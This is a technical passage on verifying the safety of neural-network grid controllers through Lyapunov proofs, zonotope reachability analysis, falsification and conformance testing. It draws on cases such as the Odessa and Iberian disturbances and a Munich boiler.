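The frequency controllers of Cui and colleagues need neither a filter nor a reachable set to guarantee stability, because each network's output rises with the local frequency deviation. To see why this is enough, let V be the kinetic and potential energy of the grid relative to its resting point, and let ω\* be the frequency deviation at which it settles. In their model, this energy changes at the rate

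dV/dt = −Σ Di (ωi − ω\*)² − Σ (ωi − ω\*)(ui(ωi) − ui(ω\*))

If ui is increasing, the two factors in the second sum always have the same sign, so the controllers can only remove energy. The paper's proof adds a small extra term to V to show that the grid settles exponentially fast.

A network with one hidden layer of ReLUs can guarantee this shape. As the frequency deviation grows, the neurons switch on one after another, and the slope of the output is the sum of the weights of the active neurons. Training can change the weights as long as none of these sums is negative. Clipping the output to the inverter's limits preserves the property.

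The restriction did not reduce performance in the paper's tests on a 39-bus grid. Training also converged for a network without the restriction, but that network had a higher training loss and caused large oscillations when installed. The restricted networks' average loss, which combines the largest frequency deviation with control effort, was about 11% lower than that of the best linear droop law.

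The proof relies on a much simpler grid model than the simulations. It fixes every voltage at 1 per unit, ignores line losses and reactive power, and describes each generator by its angle and speed alone, without a governor. It also assumes that the controller responds instantly to an exact measurement. The proof sets no upper limit on the slope of the controller's response, but a steep response can cause oscillations when the measurement is delayed or sampled.

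The stated region of stability is also too large. The theorem covers any starting speed, provided that neighbouring angles start less than 90 degrees apart. But the energy argument works only while the angles stay in that range, and a fast rotor can leave it. In the single-generator example from the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, a rotor that starts at an angle of 0.29 with a speed of 2 falls out of step if the controller is weak. A sound version of the theorem would cover only starting states with too little energy for the angle differences to reach 90 degrees.

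A controller that barely responds can also satisfy the Lyapunov condition, and it would let the generator with a 34.5 MW shortfall settle near 58.5 Hz. According to Albustami and colleagues, later work adds frequency limits by combining the Lyapunov condition with a barrier condition, but it still uses reduced models that omit bus voltages.

### Comparing guarantees and costs

| Method | What it guarantees | Main requirement | Effect on control |
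|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | Safety up to a time horizon, for any policy | Limits tight enough for the proof to succeed | None on commands within the limits, but tight limits reduce useful support |
| Barrier filter | Safety for as long as a suitable command exists | A valid barrier function, and the state or good local measurements | Changes commands near the limits and may slow or prevent recovery |
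| Action projection | Safety up to a time horizon, longer with an invariant set | Reachable sets available in real time | Makes the smallest correction that the computed set allows |
| Increasing local response | Stability, but not frequency or voltage limits | A lossless grid with fixed voltages and an instant response | Excludes some control laws, with no loss seen in the published test |

Command limits are the easiest method to apply to the nonlinear grid models that zonotope methods already handle. They suit a controller with little power relative to the disturbances, because even its worst commands have little effect on the grid. A controller that must correct a large power shortfall needs enough power to do serious harm, so a proof that allows it any command within the limits will usually fail.

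Action projection is the hardest to run on a full grid model. The zonotope program of Albustami and colleagues took about four seconds for each 0.02-second step of the 39-bus grid, which is about 200 times too slow for real-time use. Computing sets in advance for every operating condition would multiply the computation.

For local frequency control, an analyst could combine a restricted network with a reachability proof. If training also caps the slope at c, the command always lies between zero and cω. The reachability program could then treat the controller as extra damping with an uncertain coefficient between zero and c, without examining the individual weights. Unlike a command that can take any value within fixed limits, this one can never push a rotor further in the direction it is already deviating. A successful computation on a DAE model would also show that frequency and voltage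 stay within their limits, which the Lyapunov proof doesn't cover.

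## When the proof fails: telling a loose set from an unsafe grid

A computed tube that crosses a limit may be a false alarm, so the engineer has to decide whether to refine the computation or change the controller. Refinement cannot prove an unsafe grid safe, and retraining a controller that is already sound wastes effort.

### Bracketing the true peak

The true peak is the largest frequency deviation that any allowed initial state and disturbance can cause in the model. The over-approximation contains every trajectory, so it gives an upper bound on the true peak. A single simulation gives a lower bound if it is accurate and uses the same model, controller timing and disturbance set.

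Suppose the limit is 0.5 Hz, the over-approximation peaks at 0.58 Hz, and the worst of many simulations peaks at 0.31 Hz. The true peak lies between 0.31 and 0.58 Hz, so the over-approximation is too high by at most 0.27 Hz and may be exact. The limit is inside this range, so the model could be safe or unsafe. Proving safety would require lowering the upper bound by at least 0.08 Hz, which is possible only if the true peak is below the limit.

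The failed computation still proves that the deviation never exceeds 0.58 Hz up to the horizon. If the relays act at 0.6 Hz, that bound may be enough for the engineer.

Further work can raise the lower bound or reduce the upper one:

| New result | Range for the true peak | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A simulation reaches 0.52 Hz | 0.52 to 0.58 Hz | Unsafe |
| A tighter set peaks at 0.48 Hz | 0.31 to 0.48 Hz | Safe |
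| A simulation reaches 0.45 Hz and a tighter set peaks at 0.53 Hz | 0.45 to 0.53 Hz | Undecided |

### Searching for a counterexample

Random simulations are poor at finding the worst case when the disturbance can vary over time. In the single-generator example, the power shortfall lies between 20 and 34.5 MW. Holding it at either extreme for two seconds shifts the final frequency by 0.093 Hz from the middle of its range. If each simulation instead draws a new random shortfall every 0.1 seconds, high and low values mostly cancel. The largest shift in 50 such simulations is typically about 0.03 Hz, a third of the largest shift possible in the model.

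Falsification searches for a violation using optimisation instead of random draws. After each simulation, the program adjusts the initial state and the disturbance to maximise the peak deviation. If it finds no violation, the grid may still be unsafe, because the optimiser may have stopped at a local maximum.

The over-approximation can supply a good first guess at which case to simulate. For the generator with a 10 MW battery, the set after two seconds was −0.348 + 0.128 β1 − 0.093 β2 + 0.014 β3. Its lowest point is at β1 = −1, β2 = 1 and β3 = −1, where the battery charges at full power during the largest shortfall, from the lowest possible starting frequency. Simulating this case gives a deviation of 0.58 Hz, so the bound is exact here and the violation is real.

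On a nonlinear grid, some of the factors β represent linearisation error rather than a physical disturbance, so the simulation has to leave them out. If the simulation then reaches only 0.33 Hz, the set is probably too large, although a different disturbance might still do worse.

Reachable sets can also narrow the search for counterexamples. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) studies control programs that can take several branches in each period. Its method groups the possible branch sequences and uses reachability analysis to label each group safe, unsafe or uncertain. It then discards the safe groups and searches the rest. In tests on a water tank and a car engine, this cut search time by up to 98%. The same approach might suit a learned policy that switches transmission lines, where the possible action sequences also multiply.

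### Inner approximations

An inner approximation contains only reachable states, so it gives a guaranteed lower bound on the reachable set that doesn't depend on a lucky search. Goubault and Putot point out that if it overlaps the unsafe states, the system can actually reach some of them.

Goubault and Putot's *RINO* computes inner and outer sets together for systems with neural controllers, using bounds on how strongly the result depends on each uncertain input. Suppose a load lies between 20 and 40 MW, and the program has established that a 30 MW load causes a deviation between 0.29 and 0.31 Hz and that each additional megawatt adds between 0.008 and 0.012 Hz.

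- At 40 MW the deviation is at least 0.29 + 0.08 = 0.37 Hz and at most 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.43 Hz.
- At 20 MW it is at most 0.31 − 0.08 = 0.23 Hz and at least 0.29 − 0.12 = 0.17 Hz.

The deviation changes continuously with the load, so it takes every value from 0.23 to 0.37 Hz and none outside 0.17 to 0.43 Hz.

The inner range is empty if the program cannot rule out a slope near zero, even though some states are reachable. In a test with a neural cruise controller, the inner range for the controlled car's position was 74% as wide as the outer range, so the outer range was at most 36% wider than the true range. For the same car's speed and acceleration, the inner ranges were empty. The method also needs smooth activation functions, so it cannot handle ReLU networks.

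*Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis* (2024) takes a geometric approach. In a system without free disturbances, trajectories from different starting states never meet, so the boundary of the initial set becomes the boundary of the reachable set. The program encloses every state reached from the initial boundary and removes this enclosure, leaving an inner approximation. A grid with fluctuating renewable output has free disturbances, so this argument does not apply to it directly.

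### What 50 samples inside a tube show

Studies often report that all their simulated trajectories lay inside the computed tube, as Albustami and colleagues do for 50 samples in each of their two certified cases. This is a useful check of the code, because a trajectory outside the tube would reveal a mistake, but it is not very sensitive. If 6% of trajectories drawn the same way left the tube, a sample of 50 would still include none of them about one time in 20.

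The check also does not measure tightness, since a tube ten times as wide would contain the same 50 trajectories. To judge tightness, the analyst has to compare the tube's width with the spread of the samples. On the 39-bus grid, the tube for each generator's speed was 0.107 to 0.117 Hz wide at the end. Albustami and colleagues plot samples inside it but don't report their spread. Even that figure would give only an upper bound on the tube's excess width. In the generator example, random samples would make an exact set look about three times too wide.

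For a system with only a few state variables, a Hamilton-Jacobi solution can be a more reliable reference, as in the comparison by Lin and colleagues.

### Finding the source of the excess

If the search finds no violation, the next step is to find out what makes the set so large. The analyst can switch off one possible cause at a time and repeat both the reachability computation and the simulations. Suppose the tests for the 0.58 Hz case gave these results:

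| Change | Computed peak | Worst simulated peak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 Hz | 0.31 Hz | 0.27 Hz |
| Disturbance range halved | 0.38 Hz | 0.20 Hz | 0.18 Hz |
| Time step halved | 0.57 Hz | 0.31 Hz | 0.26 Hz |
| Maximum zonotope order doubled | 0.56 Hz | 0.31 Hz | 0.25 Hz |
| Linearisation error set to zero | 0.54 Hz | 0.31 Hz | 0.23 Hz |
| Network replaced by a linear control law | 0.43 Hz | 0.30 Hz | 0.13 Hz |

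Halving the disturbance lowers the computed peak the most, but it also lowers the simulated peak, so much of the drop reflects a real change in the grid's behavior. Replacing the network hardly changes the simulations but halves the gap between the computed and simulated peaks. The enclosure of the network is therefore probably the main source of the gap, and shortening the time step would waste computing time.

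Only the runs with a shorter step or a higher order still bound the original model. The other runs change the problem, so their results cannot be part of a proof, even if the peak falls below 0.5 Hz.

The reductions are also not additive, because a looser enclosure of the network widens the set of states, and the linearisation error grows with the square of that width. Fixing the largest cause may shrink the others, so the tests are worth repeating after each fix.

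A program can make this diagnosis easier by recording each error separately. The zonotope program of Albustami and colleagues already computes separate bounds for the curvature of the differential equations, the error in eliminating the voltages, and the filter's commands. Printing these bounds at every step would show which grows first.

### Remedies and what they cost

A shorter time step may tighten the computed set. Halving the step roughly doubles the work on the grid equations but does not add enclosures of the neural network, because their number depends on the control period. Goubault and Putot found that shorter steps did not always tighten their sets, because the program then has to re-enclose the set more often. If a shorter step makes the result worse, wrapping is a likely cause.

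Doubling the maximum order of a zonotope allows twice as many segment vectors, which doubles the computation for each linear map. It also roughly quadruples the number of pairs of segment vectors in the linearisation error, which already takes more computation than any other part of Althoff's algorithm.

Splitting the initial set by halving the range of k variables produces 2^k pieces. For Althoff's 14-bus fault, halving three variables would give eight pieces and take about 3.4 hours if each piece took the original 26 minutes. Halving all 15 would give 32,768 pieces and take about 19 months, although the pieces can run in parallel.

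Splitting the initial set works best when that set causes most of the excess. It does little to reduce the excess caused by a wide disturbance set, because every piece is analyzed with the same disturbances. Splitting the disturbance range too is valid only for a quantity that stays constant. A fluctuating load can move from one half of its range to the other, so the analysis would have to consider every sequence of halves.

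Everett and colleagues reduce computation by splitting the set of starting states only where it helps. Their program first simulates trajectories from random starting states and records the extremes. It then halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond these extremes, and repeats. A piece whose computed set lies within the extremes needs no further splitting, because it does not enlarge the combined set. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) bounds the inaccuracy of the computed boxes using contraction theory, which studies how quickly neighbouring trajectories converge or separate. The bound assumes that the controller acts continuously.

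If some pieces pass and others fail, the analyst can accept a smaller initial set and certify only the pieces that pass. The certificate then covers fewer operating conditions. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) automates a similar idea by looking for the largest set of starting states whose computed future states stay inside a target. One version shrinks an outer estimate until the proof succeeds. Another tests individual starting states first and builds a box from those that pass.

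**Splitting neurons.** Treating the two linear pieces of an undecided ReLU as separate cases removes its enclosure error, but 20 such neurons could require about a million cases. Branch-and-bound avoids most of these by splitting a case further only when its result is inconclusive. Li and colleagues describe alpha-beta-CROWN as returning "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", so users can tell a timeout from a violation.

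### Refinement driven by the limit itself

An engineer usually has to choose the time step and the zonotope order by trial and error. Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2022), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets*, automate this for linear systems:

1. The program picks an allowed error ε from a few simulations.
2. It adjusts the time step and order until the outer set is nowhere further than ε from the exact one.
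3. It shrinks the outer set by ε to obtain an inner one.
4. If the outer set lies within the limits, the system is safe. If the inner set crosses a limit, the system is unsafe. Otherwise the program reduces ε and starts again.

Suppose the outer set peaks at 0.58 Hz. If ε is 0.1 Hz, the true peak is at least 0.48 Hz, which neither proves nor rules out a violation. If the program reduces ε to 0.05 Hz and the outer peak hardly changes, the true peak is at least 0.53 Hz, which proves a violation.

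The algorithm can make the error as small as necessary because it computes each set from the initial set instead of the previous one, which avoids wrapping. So the loop eventually gives an answer unless the true peak exactly equals the limit. For a model of a space station module with 270 state variables, the algorithm proved one specification in 75 seconds and disproved another in 191 seconds. The toolbox CORA, tuned by experts, took 59 and 38 seconds, but for the second specification it only failed to find a proof, which is much easier than disproving it.

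The inner set is empty whenever some state variable has no uncertainty, such as a planned load profile stored as part of the state. Wetzlinger and colleagues suggest using ordinary falsification in such cases. For a single frequency limit, the bound on the distance alone would be enough, since some reachable state must lie within ε of the outer peak.

The main restriction is that the model must be linear. No comparable guarantee exists for the nonlinear grid equations with a neural controller, so an analyst working with them may run out of time while the limit still lies between the lower and upper bounds.

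### Training controllers that are easier to prove safe

Engineers can train a network whose commands are easy to enclose, rather than improve the analysis. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) do this in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method surrounds each measured state with a small zonotope of possible measurement errors, whereas ordinary training uses the measured state alone. The method then computes a zonotope that contains all the resulting commands. The training objective rewards good control at the centre and penalises the width of the command set.

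This training method was tested on a navigation task, a pendulum and simplified quadrotors, using networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons. Its controllers passed verification with measurement errors up to nine times as large as those that controllers from other training methods could tolerate. The table shows verification times for the navigation task.

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
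|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 s | 2.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 s | 21 s |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 4.5 s |
| NNV | Not verified | 1,903 s |

The results from the other three tools make it unlikely that CORA's gain came from a network tailored to CORA, which uses the same kind of set as the training method.

Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as usual when the method penalised only the width of the command set, and four to five times as long when it also passed sets through the critic, a second network that estimates future reward. The controllers also became more cautious. The most robust quadrotor controller climbed more slowly and reached its target later, and with small measurement errors its guaranteed performance could be worse than that of a standard controller.

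This trade-off could matter more for frequency control. The simplest way for a controller to narrow its range of commands is to respond less to the measured frequency, but this also gives the grid less support after a plant fails. Training could then reduce the excess in the computed set while increasing the true peak. An engineer should compare the computed peak with the limit rather than judge the controller by the width of its command set.

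Wendl and colleagues also tested controllers trained against simulated attacks, meaning measurement errors chosen to mislead the network. These controllers did well against the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of standard controllers. The authors see this as a lack of robustness to other attacks. Loose enclosures could also explain part of the result, because the guarantee depends on how the controller behaves and on how tightly the tool can bound that behavior.

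*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) measured this gap for policies that act on camera images. It divided the width of the computed command set by the effect of the strongest attack found inside the same set of inputs. The median ratio was about 16 with set-based training and over 500 with the three alternatives. Even at a ratio of 16, a failed proof could easily be a false alarm.

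## Whether the sets contain real transients

A reachability program accounts for every approximation it makes in solving the model's equations, but it cannot account for differences between those equations and the grid. Engineers therefore have to determine whether anything the model omits could take a real trajectory outside the computed set.

### Why a sound computation can miss a real trajectory

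Suppose the model of the closed loop is dx/dt = f(x, u), while the real grid follows

dx/dt = f(x, u) + e

where e is everything the model gets wrong. A sound program encloses every trajectory for which e is zero. It can bound the linearisation error because it has both the nonlinear equations and their tangent. It has no more accurate model from which to bound e.

In the single-generator example, the reachable set after two seconds runs from 59.55 to 59.76 Hz. If the generator's real inertia is 15% lower than the model's, the frequency can fall to 59.48 Hz, which is outside the set and below the 59.5 Hz limit. The set is exact for the model, so a shorter time step or a higher zonotope order would not help.

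Conservatism can hide model errors. A loose tube contains trajectories that the model could never produce, so measured trajectories that fall inside it are weak evidence that the model is accurate.

### Converter control and phase-locked loops

The fastest omitted dynamics are usually those of power electronics, which act within milliseconds. A grid-following inverter has to keep its current in step with the grid's alternating voltage. It does this with a phase-locked loop (PLL), which adjusts an internal clock until the clock's angle matches that of the measured voltage. The loop also provides the inverter's estimate of the frequency. In a simple version, the estimated deviation is

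ω̂ = K ε

where ε is the measured angle minus the clock's angle and K is a gain.

Suppose a nearby load switches on and instantly shifts the voltage angle by 10 degrees (0.175 radians). With K = 20 per second, the PLL outputs a frequency deviation of 3.5 radians per second (0.56 Hz), although no rotor has changed speed. The error decays to about 0.08 Hz after 0.1 seconds.

The July 2026 comparison by Ajeyemi and colleagues of their linear tubes with EMT simulations of a 39-bus grid shows a brief mismatch of this kind. The linear model omits much of what the EMT model contains:

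| Part of the grid | Linear model | Added in the EMT model |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional generators | Rotor motion, governor with one lag | Rotor flux, voltage regulator, stabiliser, more detailed governor |
| Lines | DC power flow | Changing currents and voltages on each line |
| Grid-forming inverters | Swing equation | Reactive-power droop, voltage control, output filter |
| Grid-following inverter | Power proportional to frequency deviation | PLL, power and current control, output filter |

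In the first scenario, load rose suddenly at two buses. The tubes contained most of the 30 simulated trajectories, but the frequency at the grid-following inverter left its tube for about 0.1 seconds right after the change. Ajeyemi and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a PLL in their model, which computes the inverter's frequency from the frequencies of the generators and grid-forming inverters, and those cannot jump. In the second scenario, net load dropped by 85 to 115 MW at one bus and, 0.75 seconds later, by 130 to 170 MW at another. The 30 trajectories again agreed closely with the tubes.

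This is a good result for such a simple model. A tenth of a second is less than 2% of the six-second horizon, and a mismatch that short hardly matters for a limit on the grid's overall frequency. It matters more for a learned controller that takes its frequency from a PLL. A controller that acts every 0.02 seconds would issue about five commands in that time using measurements outside the computed set. The enclosure of the network would not cover those commands, and their effect on the grid could outlast the mismatch. An analyst could model the PLL, which adds a few state variables per inverter, or allow for a larger measurement error just after each disturbance.

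The EMT simulation is also only a model. It averages over converter switching, and Ajeyemi and colleagues list no protective relays among its components. Agreement between the two models therefore provides little evidence about transients in which equipment disconnects.

### Exciters and governors

Ajeyemi and colleagues fix all bus voltages on the grounds that voltage regulation is faster than the frequency dynamics. Exciters do respond within a fraction of a second, but this assumption works only as long as the regulators can hold the voltages, and a real exciter's output voltage has a ceiling. If a regulator with a gain of 200 measures a voltage 0.05 per unit too low, it raises its field voltage command by 10 per unit. If the exciter can add only 4 per unit, a model without the ceiling greatly overstates the generator's support.

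Other limiters act later, such as the over-excitation limiter, which lets the field current exceed its rating for several seconds and then reduces it to keep the rotor from overheating. The voltage certificate of Albustami and colleagues covers 1.5 seconds, so it would end before such a limiter acted, even if their model included one.

Governors respond over seconds, and many have a deadband to avoid constant small valve movements. With a deadband of 0.036 Hz, a typical value in North America, a governor would not respond over the first third of the 0.1 Hz range in Albustami and colleagues' 39-bus certificate. Their model has no deadbands, so its governors respond as soon as the frequency moves. This omission matters most in mild disturbances, the ones researchers have managed to certify.

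### Delay in the learned controller

A controller that acts on old measurements can destabilise a grid that it would stabilise without delay. Suppose a battery at the example generator injects c megawatts for each hertz of deviation, based on the frequency τ seconds earlier. Without other damping,

M dω/dt = −c ω(t − τ)

This system is stable only if cτ/M is less than π/2. With M = 133 and c = 500, the longest tolerable delay is about 0.42 seconds, and doubling c halves that limit. A local frequency controller's delay should be well below it. A central controller, such as Shamseldein's transformer for 48 generators, takes longer because it has to collect measurements from the whole grid and send commands back.

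Reachability analysis can treat a short delay as measurement error. If the frequency changes by at most 0.26 Hz per second, a measurement that is 0.1 seconds old is off by at most 0.026 Hz. The program adds this to the sensor's own error before it bounds the network's output, then checks that the computed tube stays within the assumed rate of change. The method is valid but conservative because it lets the error vary freely within its bound, whereas a real delay always returns an earlier value of the same signal.

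Fast events do not appear in a model with a long sampling period. For example, the mismatch at the grid-following inverter could begin and end within a single one-second step of the model Gates and colleagues used.

### The Odessa disturbance

Protection is the most serious omission, because it can turn a harmless transient into a large loss of power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, describes an example in *May June 2021 Odessa Disturbance*. On 9 May 2021, normal protection cleared a fault on the Texas grid, but solar output still fell by more than 1,100 MW, at plants up to 200 miles from the fault.

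NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Webinar* (2021) describes one cause. Inverters from one manufacturer shut down when the voltage angle shifted suddenly past a threshold, set to 10 degrees by default, to keep the PLL from becoming unstable. This reduced output by 239 MW at one plant and 150 MW at another. NERC had seen the same behaviour in several earlier events. High voltage at the inverter terminals was another cause.

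A distant fault can shift the angle this much. According to *Large Angle Deviation in Grid-Following IBRs Upon Grid Voltage Dip*, the fault lowered the voltage on the 345-kilovolt network by about 30%. Suppose a solar plant sends a constant current I, in phase with its own voltage, through a reactance X to a point where the voltage is V. The plant's angle θ relative to that point satisfies

sin θ = X I / V

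With X = 0.4 and I = 1 per unit, θ is 23.6 degrees when V is 1 and 34.8 degrees when V drops to 0.7. This 11-degree shift would trip the inverter. A model that fixes every voltage at 1 shows no shift. A full DAE model can compute the shift, but it keeps the plant connected unless someone has added a shutdown rule.

A reachability study with such a model would have covered the fault, its clearance and the rotor swings, and might well have proved the grid safe. The real grid lost more power than the largest plant in the 30,000 MW example supplies. If the example grid lost both its 1,000 MW plant and 1,100 MW of solar output, the frequency would fall at about 0.54 Hz per second and reach 59.5 Hz in about one second instead of two.

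One remedy, which requires no extra dynamics, is to add every trip threshold to the set of unsafe states, including a sudden angle shift of 10 degrees at each affected plant. If the tube avoids them all, no plant trips in the model, so leaving out the trip logic doesn't affect the result. If the tube reaches a threshold, the analyst has to continue with two cases, one with the plant connected and one with it disconnected.

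This works only if the model computes the relevant quantity accurately and the analyst knows the settings. At Odessa, the shutdown function was separate from the ride-through settings, which specify the disturbances an inverter should withstand. An analyst who included only the ride-through settings would have missed the shutdown function. The manufacturer has disabled the function in newer inverters but removes it from existing plants only on request, so two similar solar plants may respond differently to the same fault.

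### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel attributes the blackout to a combination of oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, differences in how plants and operators regulate voltage, rapid reductions in output, generator disconnections in Spain, and uneven stabilisation capabilities.

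The trade publication Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* also lists protection settings and grid operators' limited ability to monitor small, distributed plants. It puts the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, all of the demand in both countries. According to Power Peak Digest, wind, solar and solar-thermal plants producing more than 2,500 MW, about a tenth of the Spanish load, tripped early in the sequence. By comparison, the load tubes that Albustami and colleagues certified allow deviations of about 1%.

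High voltage can disconnect plants, which can raise the voltage further. Suppose four plants each absorb 0.2 per unit of reactive power through a shared reactance of 0.1, which lowers the local voltage. Each disconnection then raises the voltage by about 0.02. If the voltage is 1.085 and the plants trip at 1.10, losing one plant for an unrelated reason raises the voltage to 1.105. The other three then trip, raising it to about 1.165. In a model with fixed voltages, the first loss would only lower the frequency a little.

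The table compares mechanisms from the two events with a smooth electromechanical model, which has rotor motion, governors and network equations but no switching.

| Mechanism | Event | Treatment in a smooth model |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after a jump in voltage angle | Odessa | Absent |
| Trips on high voltage at the inverter | Odessa | Absent |
| Plants disconnecting one after another | Iberia | Absent, unless the analyst schedules each trip |
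| Gaps in reactive-power control | Iberia | Absent with DC power flow; in a DAE model, only if the analyst knows about them |
| Oscillations | Iberia | Includes swings between generators, but not oscillations caused by converter control |

A more detailed model would remove only some of these gaps. If a plant's voltage control differs from what the operator believes, or if operators cannot see a group of small solar plants, the equations will be wrong however many state variables they have. The grid certificates described so far also cover at most a few seconds, while the Iberian cascade took about 90 seconds. Covering that long a period would require modeling slower equipment, such as transformers that adjust their voltage ratio in steps.

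### Adding measured error to the model

Another approach is to measure how wrong the model is and include that error in the proof. A model is conformant if its behaviours include those observed in the real system. To test this, engineers record a transient, compute the model's reachable set for the same starting state and inputs, and check that every measurement lies inside the set. If one does not, they add a bounded disturbance:

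dx/dt = f(x, u) + e, with e in E

The error set E is then enlarged until the reachable set contains all the measurements. The reachability program treats E like any other disturbance, so a certificate for the enlarged model also covers the real system as long as the model's error stays within E.

Suppose the example generator's measured frequency ends each 0.1-second step between 0.002 Hz below and 0.001 Hz above the model's prediction. The error in the rate of change is then between −0.02 and 0.01 Hz per second. Adding this range to the model lowers the two-second bound from 59.55 to 59.51 Hz, so the proof still succeeds. If the range extended to −0.03 Hz per second, the bound would be 59.49 Hz and the proof would fail.

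Any finite set of recordings may miss the largest error, mainly because rare events may be absent from it. NERC describes the May 2021 Odessa event as the first widespread loss of solar output on the Texas grid, although similar events had occurred in California. An error set fitted to earlier Texas data would have contained nothing like it. A sudden loss of 1,100 MW is better modeled as a separate trip event than by enlarging E, because an E that large would allow the loss to come and go at any moment.

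A learned controller also changes which states the grid reaches, so an error set fitted while droop controllers ran the grid may be too small once a neural network drives the same equipment harder. Engineers would need new recordings with the neural network in control, but they may not want to install it before they have a proof. They could start with tight command limits and relax them as they collect data.

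### A boiler in Munich

Elguindy applied this approach to a working 450 MW combined-cycle power plant in Munich. Its boiler has a drum in which steam separates from water, and the water level must stay within 300 mm of its normal value. Water reaches the superheater if the level is too high, and tubes overheat and can rupture if it is too low. The boiler had tripped several times because the level left this range, and each trip took a generating unit off the grid. Most grid models have no variable for the water level, so they cannot predict such a trip.

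The level is hard to control because it can at first move the wrong way. When steam demand rises, the pressure drops and the bubbles in the water expand, so the level rises even though the drum is losing water. Elguindy criticises a well-known verification benchmark, also based on a steam boiler, for leaving out this effect. A proof of safety in that benchmark would not carry over to a real boiler.

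In November 2014, the plant replaced its standard controller with one that Elguindy had helped design. The new controller was not a neural network, but it relied on a mathematical model, and the operators doubted that it was safe. Elguindy collected measurements over a year, with the gas turbine's output ranging from about 70 to 120 MW, and compared them with several versions of the drum model:

| Model | Largest error in level | Largest error in pressure |
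|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21.8 mm | 0.110 bar |
| Second-order polynomial | 14.3 mm | 0.053 bar |
| Third-order polynomial | 14.1 mm | 0.051 bar |
| Full nonlinear model | 10.6 mm | 0.038 bar |

The full model was the most accurate, but the polynomials were simpler and faster to analyse. All four ran as observers, meaning that the difference between the measured and predicted outputs continuously corrected the model:

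dx/dt = P(x, u) + L e

P is the polynomial model, e is the output error, and L determines how strongly the error corrects each state. During operation, e comes from sensor measurements. These aren't available when proving something about the future, so Elguindy let e take any value up to the largest observed error. Elguindy decided how many comparisons were enough by doubling their number and checking that the error set hardly grew.

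The grid operator gives the plant five minutes' notice of a load change of up to 40 MW. Elguindy computed the reachable set for changes of this size in both directions, with uncertain starting conditions, and the water level stayed within its limits. The program used a looser but faster bound on the linearisation error to finish within the five minutes.

Elguindy calls the procedure "systematic but not formal", because no formal method can turn reality into equations. The reachability computation is rigorous once E is fixed, but E is based on a year of data from one plant. A failed sensor or a stuck valve could cause a larger error.

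### Learning an unknown part of the grid

Elguindy had physical equations for the drum. An operator may have none for a neighbouring microgrid, because its owner keeps the design private or nobody has measured its parameters. Zhou and Zhang (2021), in *Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids*, learn the missing equations from data. They divide the system into a known part, which they model with physical equations, and an unknown part, which they represent by a neural differential equation:

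dx/dt = N(x, u)

Here x contains only what the rest of the system needs from the unknown part, namely the currents it injects and any control signals it sends. The neural network N takes x and the inputs u and returns the rate of change of x. During training, a program integrates this equation from a measured starting point and adjusts the weights to bring the computed trajectory closer to the measured one. To find how each weight affects the trajectory, the program integrates a second differential equation backward in time.

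Zhou and Zhang then join N to the physical equations and compute reachable sets with zonotope bundles. The resulting nonlinear grid model includes a trained network, but the network represents part of the grid, not its controller.

The conformance step adds an interval of possible error to each equation. For each recorded trajectory, a linear programme finds the narrowest intervals for which the reachable set contains every measurement. The final error set covers the intervals from all the recordings. To keep the problem linear, the programme only checks that each measurement lies within a box around the reachable set. This test is slightly weaker than the definition of conformance, because a point near a corner of the box can lie outside the reachable set.

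The test used four connected microgrids whose sources could each vary by 20%, with one microgrid treated as unknown. Without faults, the sets from the learned model tightly enclosed those computed from the full physical equations. The sets hardly changed when a different microgrid was treated as unknown, which is a useful check because the underlying system was the same. The learned model also closely followed simulated short circuits and open circuits, although its training data contained only ordinary fluctuations.

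The comparison used a system whose equations the researchers knew, so they could check the learned sets. It does not show how well the method works with noisy measurements or undocumented protection in a real microgrid. Good predictions for a few faults also do not prove that the error intervals are wide enough for others. If an inverter has a shutdown rule like the one at Odessa that never triggers in the recordings, neither the network nor the error intervals will represent it.

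### Learning the reachable set itself

Neuro-Reachability still propagates sets step by step. A later method, Neural-ReachDyn, avoids this by training a network to output the reachable set directly. In *Learning-Based, Runtime Reachability Analysis of Microgrid Dynamics* (2025), the network outputs an ellipsoid around the possible states. The training loss, based on the lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, pushes the network towards sets that are conservative but tight. The test case is a microgrid with droop control.

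*Learning-Based Uncertain Dynamic Verification of MMC-HVDC Offshore Wind Systems* (Fu and Zhou, 2024) applied the idea to offshore wind farms connected to shore by high-voltage direct-current links. Their network generates a series of ellipsoids for any chosen level of uncertainty, so an operator need not repeat the reachability analysis for each scenario. They also decompose each ellipsoid's shape matrix to prevent the network from producing degenerate ellipsoids. Writing the matrix as A Aᵀ with A invertible is one way to ensure this, because every such product describes an ellipsoid with positive width in all directions.

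Neuro-Reachability learns the equations and then encloses their solutions, so its sets contain every trajectory of the learned model with errors in E, provided the program bounds the linearisation error correctly. Neural-ReachDyn has no such guarantee, even for a perfectly known model. A loss function can penalise an ellipsoid that is too small, but the network may still produce one for a new operating condition. Testing the ellipsoids on fresh random trajectories would give only a statistical guarantee, which may be enough to warn an operator of trouble but not for certification.

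A learned ellipsoid could still speed up a proof. Althoff's algorithm already starts from a guessed bound on the linearisation error and checks it afterwards. A program could treat the network's ellipsoids as guesses in the same way, checking at each step that no trajectory of the model can leave them. If the check succeeded, the ellipsoids would provably contain the model's trajectories, however the network had produced them.
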